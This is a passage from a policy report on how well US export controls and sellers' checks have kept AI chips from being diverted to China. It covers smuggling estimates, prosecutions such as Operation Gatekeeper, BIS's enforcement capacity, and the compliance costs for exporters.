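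In December 2024 Container Manufacturing's bank refused payments linked to the customer. The company contacted the bank and consulted an export lawyer, but according to Mondaq it didn't stop shipping while it waited for an answer. It asked the customer whether one of its partners could reissue the orders, then made two more shipments with papers that named a Turkish intermediary as the final recipient. BIS charged those two shipments as knowing violations.

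Container Manufacturing apparently made no voluntary disclosure, although BIS gave it credit for cooperating. It has to pay nearly four times the value of the goods, while Lambda may pay nothing for more than six times as many violations. Disclosure probably explains part of the difference, but how much is unclear because the cases also differ in the goods, the destinations and what BIS alleged about concealment. Container Manufacturing could have avoided the two knowing violations by holding the shipments when the bank refused the money.

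## How well the checks have prevented diversion

Nobody knows how many AI chips buyers have tried to divert or how many of those attempts a seller or an official stopped, and both figures are needed to judge how well the checks work. Researchers have instead estimated how many chips reached China despite the checks, and their ranges are wide.

### Estimates of the chips that reached China

In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year. CNAS used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. People who quote the estimate often leave out the range, as the Center for AI Safety does in its campaign for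 the Chip Security Act.

Later estimates measure computing power in H100-equivalents, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates a chip's H100-equivalent by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, and notes that this ignores memory and software.

The most detailed estimate so far is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. The ChinaTalk figures in the table also come from that paper.

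| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. One started with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which alleged that about 282,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted from the lawful supply chain. Epoch AI lowered that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered schemes. The median estimate was 530,000.

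The other calculation estimates sales by vendors in China, where reselling the chips is legal and journalists have interviewed the vendors. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by their likely yearly sales (204 to 12,000 chips each) and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median result was 700,000 chips. Epoch AI then combined the results of the two calculations, giving more weight to the first.

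The biggest weakness in Epoch AI's estimate is the detection rate. It assumes that journalists and investigators have found about 25% of diverted computing power, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud give rates of 25% and 33%. But it allows for a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote says 60%). If 100,000 diverted chips are known about, the total would be a million at a 10% rate and 125,000 at an 80% rate. Current evidence on chip smuggling doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

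Two cases account for 89% of the total alleged diversion. The Super Micro server case contributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed about 111,000. The Megaspeed figure depends on a gap between the 136,000 GPUs it reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at its sites. If the gap has an innocent explanation, which Epoch AI allows for in its model, the alleged total falls to 171,000 H100-equivalents.

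The two calculations agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent because both probably count some of the same chips. Trade statistics offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but so might ordinary bookkeeping, since importing countries usually record where goods were made and exporting countries record where they are going next. If a server is built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong, China could record it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong.

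Together, these findings are good evidence that a lot of hardware got past sellers' checks, though the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom. They don't give a failure rate for the checks. Epoch AI's median equals about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but most of the world total belongs to companies that nobody expects to divert chips. Comparing the median with sales to resellers and small data centres abroad would be more useful, but chipmakers don't normally publish those figures. The estimates also exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which the new data-centre control covers.

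### Why seizures and prosecutions can't give a rate

The Commerce and Justice Departments say prosecutors have charged 17 people in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the current administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. That number depends on how much smuggling there is, but also on how many investigators there are and where they look. It would rise if BIS hired more agents, even if smuggling stayed the same.

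Penalty totals also cover more than AI chips. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that penalties for all controlled goods rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. One case, against the chip-design software company Cadence Design Systems, accounts for $95 million of the 2025 total.

Even in known cases, the total value of the goods depends on which sales are counted. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, appears to include only $510 million from the Super Micro case, the value of the servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China in spring 2025. Including all $2.5 billion of servers that the Southeast Asian company allegedly bought would raise the total to almost $3 billion.

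Prosecutions also come late, and they rarely involve cases where a check worked, because there is usually nothing to prosecute when a seller asks a good question and the buyer disappears.

### Which records failed in the main prosecutions

The table covers the main AI-hardware prosecutions since 2025. Apart from the guilty pleas by Alan Hao Hsu in Texas and Willy Sun in New York, the cases are allegations. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* is the source for the Florida case, and NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case* is the source for the Taiwan case. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* are the sources for the Lui case.

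| Case | Alleged scheme | Record that failed | What exposed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case | Buyers lied to server suppliers about the end user | End-user statement | Anonymous tip-off |
| Janford Realtor, Florida (November 2025) | A front company shipped GPUs to China with false papers and contracts | Ownership check, end-user statement | Unclear |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas (December 2025) | A Houston company bought GPUs for Chinese customers | End-user statement, classification | A detained shipment, then a tip-off |
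| Super Micro servers, New York (March 2026) | A company in Southeast Asia passed servers on to China | End-user statement, site visit, audit | Unclear, though cameras recorded the staging of replicas |
| Thai companies, Georgia (March 2026) | Two orders for 1,250 servers in all | End-user statement | Checks by the seller and the chip maker |
| Nine defendants, Taiwan (2026) | 74 servers reached China and 56 more were on their way | Unclear, though the charges include forgery | The coast guard seized the 56 |
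| Greg Lui, California (October 2026) | $300 million of servers went through Malaysia and Singapore | End-user statement | Unclear |

Nearly every scheme relied on a false end user. The seller's own checks exposed or stopped the scheme in only one of the four cases where the cause is known. This sample is small, and it is biased because successful checks seldom lead to charges. It still suggests that tip-offs and cargo inspections catch lies that document reviews miss.

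### Operation Gatekeeper

On 8 December 2025, prosecutors in Houston announced that they had broken up a smuggling network. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October 2025.

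The Wire China, a business magazine, describes the scheme from court records. Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo, starting with a $10.8 million order for 60 boards that could each hold eight H100s. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November 2024 a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's warehouse in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore, then to Hong Kong.

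Lenovo says this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who lied, and nothing in the court documents indicates that it took part. Since a sale within the United States needs no export licence, BIS had no application to examine. Lenovo could have best protected itself by delivering only to the end user's own data centre, which would have forced Hsu to name one.

The next customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It paid Hsu $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 boards with 2,400 GPUs. This time Hsu named a Thai AI company as the end user. BIS agents detained the first shipment in Atlanta in February. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the shipment's papers misclassified the goods.

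Fortune Global's own records could also have misled an ownership check. They named one person, Wang Lei, as its owner. But a supplier's regulatory filings described Fortune Global as a subsidiary of Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, and whoever set up Fortune Global's website had used a Shengda email address.

After the Atlanta detention, the network moved to warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who owned a small technology company, directed workers to cover Nvidia's labels and barcodes with stickers for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The exporters then declared the GPUs as "adapters" and sent them to Canada. Some pallets came from another vendor, in Massachusetts.

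In early May 2025, agents received information about GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent visited the warehouse, and BIS quietly removed the goods. The smugglers apparently believed the goods had been stolen, and offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return. Benlin Yuan, an executive at a Virginia data-centre company, allegedly organised a team to inspect the boxes on 27 May. When the smugglers came back the next day with three trucks, BIS detained the goods.

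Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing scheduled for February 2026. He had agreed to buy more than 7,000 GPUs, but Epoch AI, citing his plea deal, counts only 1,776 as having reached China. So the detention and the tip-off probably stopped much of the trade, but Lenovo's questions don't seem to have stopped any of it.

### How much BIS can inspect

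Sources disagree about how many BIS officers work abroad. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) lists 11 export control officers in 2025. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas. He wants 65 (Kessler 2026). RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), relaying The Atlantic's reporting, says about a dozen of BIS's special agents are abroad. Some of these figures may count all funded posts, and others only filled ones.

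BIS has few officers abroad for this work, whether the number is 11 or 25. Mondaq reports that BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, and that officers at embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. That is around 147 checks each for 11 officers, or 65 each for 25, and the checks covered every kind of controlled product. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence. At the 2024 volume of more than 45,000 licence applications, that is about one such check for every 830 applications.

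Officers also cannot enter a foreign data centre on their own authority, so they depend on the company and the host government. BIS agents checked Megaspeed's premises in June 2025 with Singapore's help. A less willing government could delay a visit long enough for the servers to be removed. Sellers can also slow an investigation. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore complained about Super Micro's cooperation, but that the company rejects the complaint and says it has been responsive.

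BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and its enforcement posts from 299 to 669. Congress was still considering the request in late November 2026. Money alone may not be enough. Former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees left in 18 months, and the Commerce Department admits it temporarily assigned BIS agents to protect the commerce secretary. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needs. The department's inspector general began a review of BIS's oversight of advanced chips on 20 November.

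### Whether sellers' checks work

Until recently Nvidia maintained that its checks had found nothing wrong. In November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had followed up every concern, sampled data centres around the world and "found no diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Hsu had pleaded guilty by then, but prosecutors had not yet announced the plea.

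Nvidia now makes a narrower claim. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". His claim about what Nvidia believed may well be true, but it leaves open how hard the company looked for diversion. Dan Traficonte of Northeastern University told CBS News that a sophisticated customer could have deceived Nvidia even if the company did everything the law required. The replica servers in the New York case are an example of how a customer could do this.

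Nvidia also argues that large systems are too complex to smuggle, and says it won't repair restricted products. AI policy analyst Lennart Heim partly agrees. He told The Wire China that schemes like Hsu's are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more GPUs that leading AI companies need, but could supply research institutes or military users. In the New York case, however, prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of complete servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Complexity may limit what a buyer can build from small batches, but it apparently didn't prevent diversion on that scale.

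Many legislators think sellers don't want to know whether their chips are diverted. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of "willful blindness". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accusing him of putting national security at risk for profit. US prosecutors, however, treat Nvidia as a witness, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*.

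BIS's penalties are better evidence that incentives are weak. BIS completed 53 administrative cases in fiscal year 2025, with penalties totaling $108 million. Excluding Cadence, the average was about $250,000, which is trivial compared with a $170 million server order. Civil penalties have since risen to more than $258 million in the first six and a half months of fiscal year 2026, but none of the prosecutions in the table is against a chip maker or a major server maker.

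Sellers can point to sales they have given up or lost through caution. In the Georgia case, the hardware company lost the $170 million order because it and the chip maker kept asking questions. Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed long before BIS listed it, though critics can argue that Nvidia acted only after investigators had asked for its records. The Georgia case is the stronger example, and it shows that a seller can expose a false end user by trying to verify it independently. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asks whether Lenovo should have done more independent verification.

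Exporters and their lawyers also complain that the 2026 rules hold them responsible for tenants with whom they have no contract. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that BIS is engaging less with industry while it steps up enforcement. Operation Gatekeeper supports part of the exporters' complaint, since Lenovo could not see the payments from Fortune Global to Hsu. But the new rule requires evidence of the data centre's own customer checks, which an honest operator can normally provide. The complaint is strongest where a tenant resells computing power, because even the operator may not know who is using it. BIS could help by explaining how much evidence is "sufficient".

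Other proposals would rely less on sellers. The Center for AI Safety wants chips that can report their location. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify distributors and require the use of approved logistics companies, which would report to BIS and use digital waybills.

Approved carriers might have caught Hsu's first shipment, when a courier took a supposedly domestic order to Hong Kong. Certification would have helped less in the New York case, because the defendants include a co-founder of the manufacturer. Location verification could reveal a missing chip without relying on paperwork. However, the Chip Security Act's current text covers chips sent abroad, and Hsu told Lenovo that his first order would stay in the United States.

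Licensing has one advantage over private checks, which is that BIS can use intelligence that sellers lack. It was already investigating Megaspeed in 2024, when the public lists showed nothing about the company. With so few pre-licence visits, however, BIS will often have to judge an application from the same documents the buyer gave the seller.

Grunewald also favours a bill that would reward people who report export violations. Tip-offs helped expose two of the schemes in the table, and a reward would cost honest exporters nothing. But rewards might not deter smugglers much unless sentences are heavy enough. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

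### Cost, delay and lost sales

Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for what these checks cost sellers of AI hardware. BIS's paperwork estimates are a poor substitute. For example, BIS estimates that an application to sell H200s to China takes only 17 minutes.

Licensing delays are easier to see than prevented diversion. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* notes that BIS did not mention its backlog of licence applications in its budget request. It also cites reports that BIS put some licences on hold in 2025 and told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. November's licence requirement for five more countries will probably add to the backlog.

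The best-known figures for lost sales reflect limits on what Nvidia could sell to China, rather than the effect of the checks. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, and Epoch AI notes that China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them. Better or cheaper paperwork would not have saved those sales. The sales lost to the checks themselves would be those to honest customers who gave up or bought from someone else. The Georgia order doesn't belong in that total, because the seller was right to lose it.

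BIS is accepting comments on the Remote Access Rule until 18 January 2027, 60 days after publication. Exporters who want changes would make a stronger case with numbers, such as the staff hours each sale takes, how many operators refused to describe their tenant checks, and how many of those operators' orders the exporters then lost.
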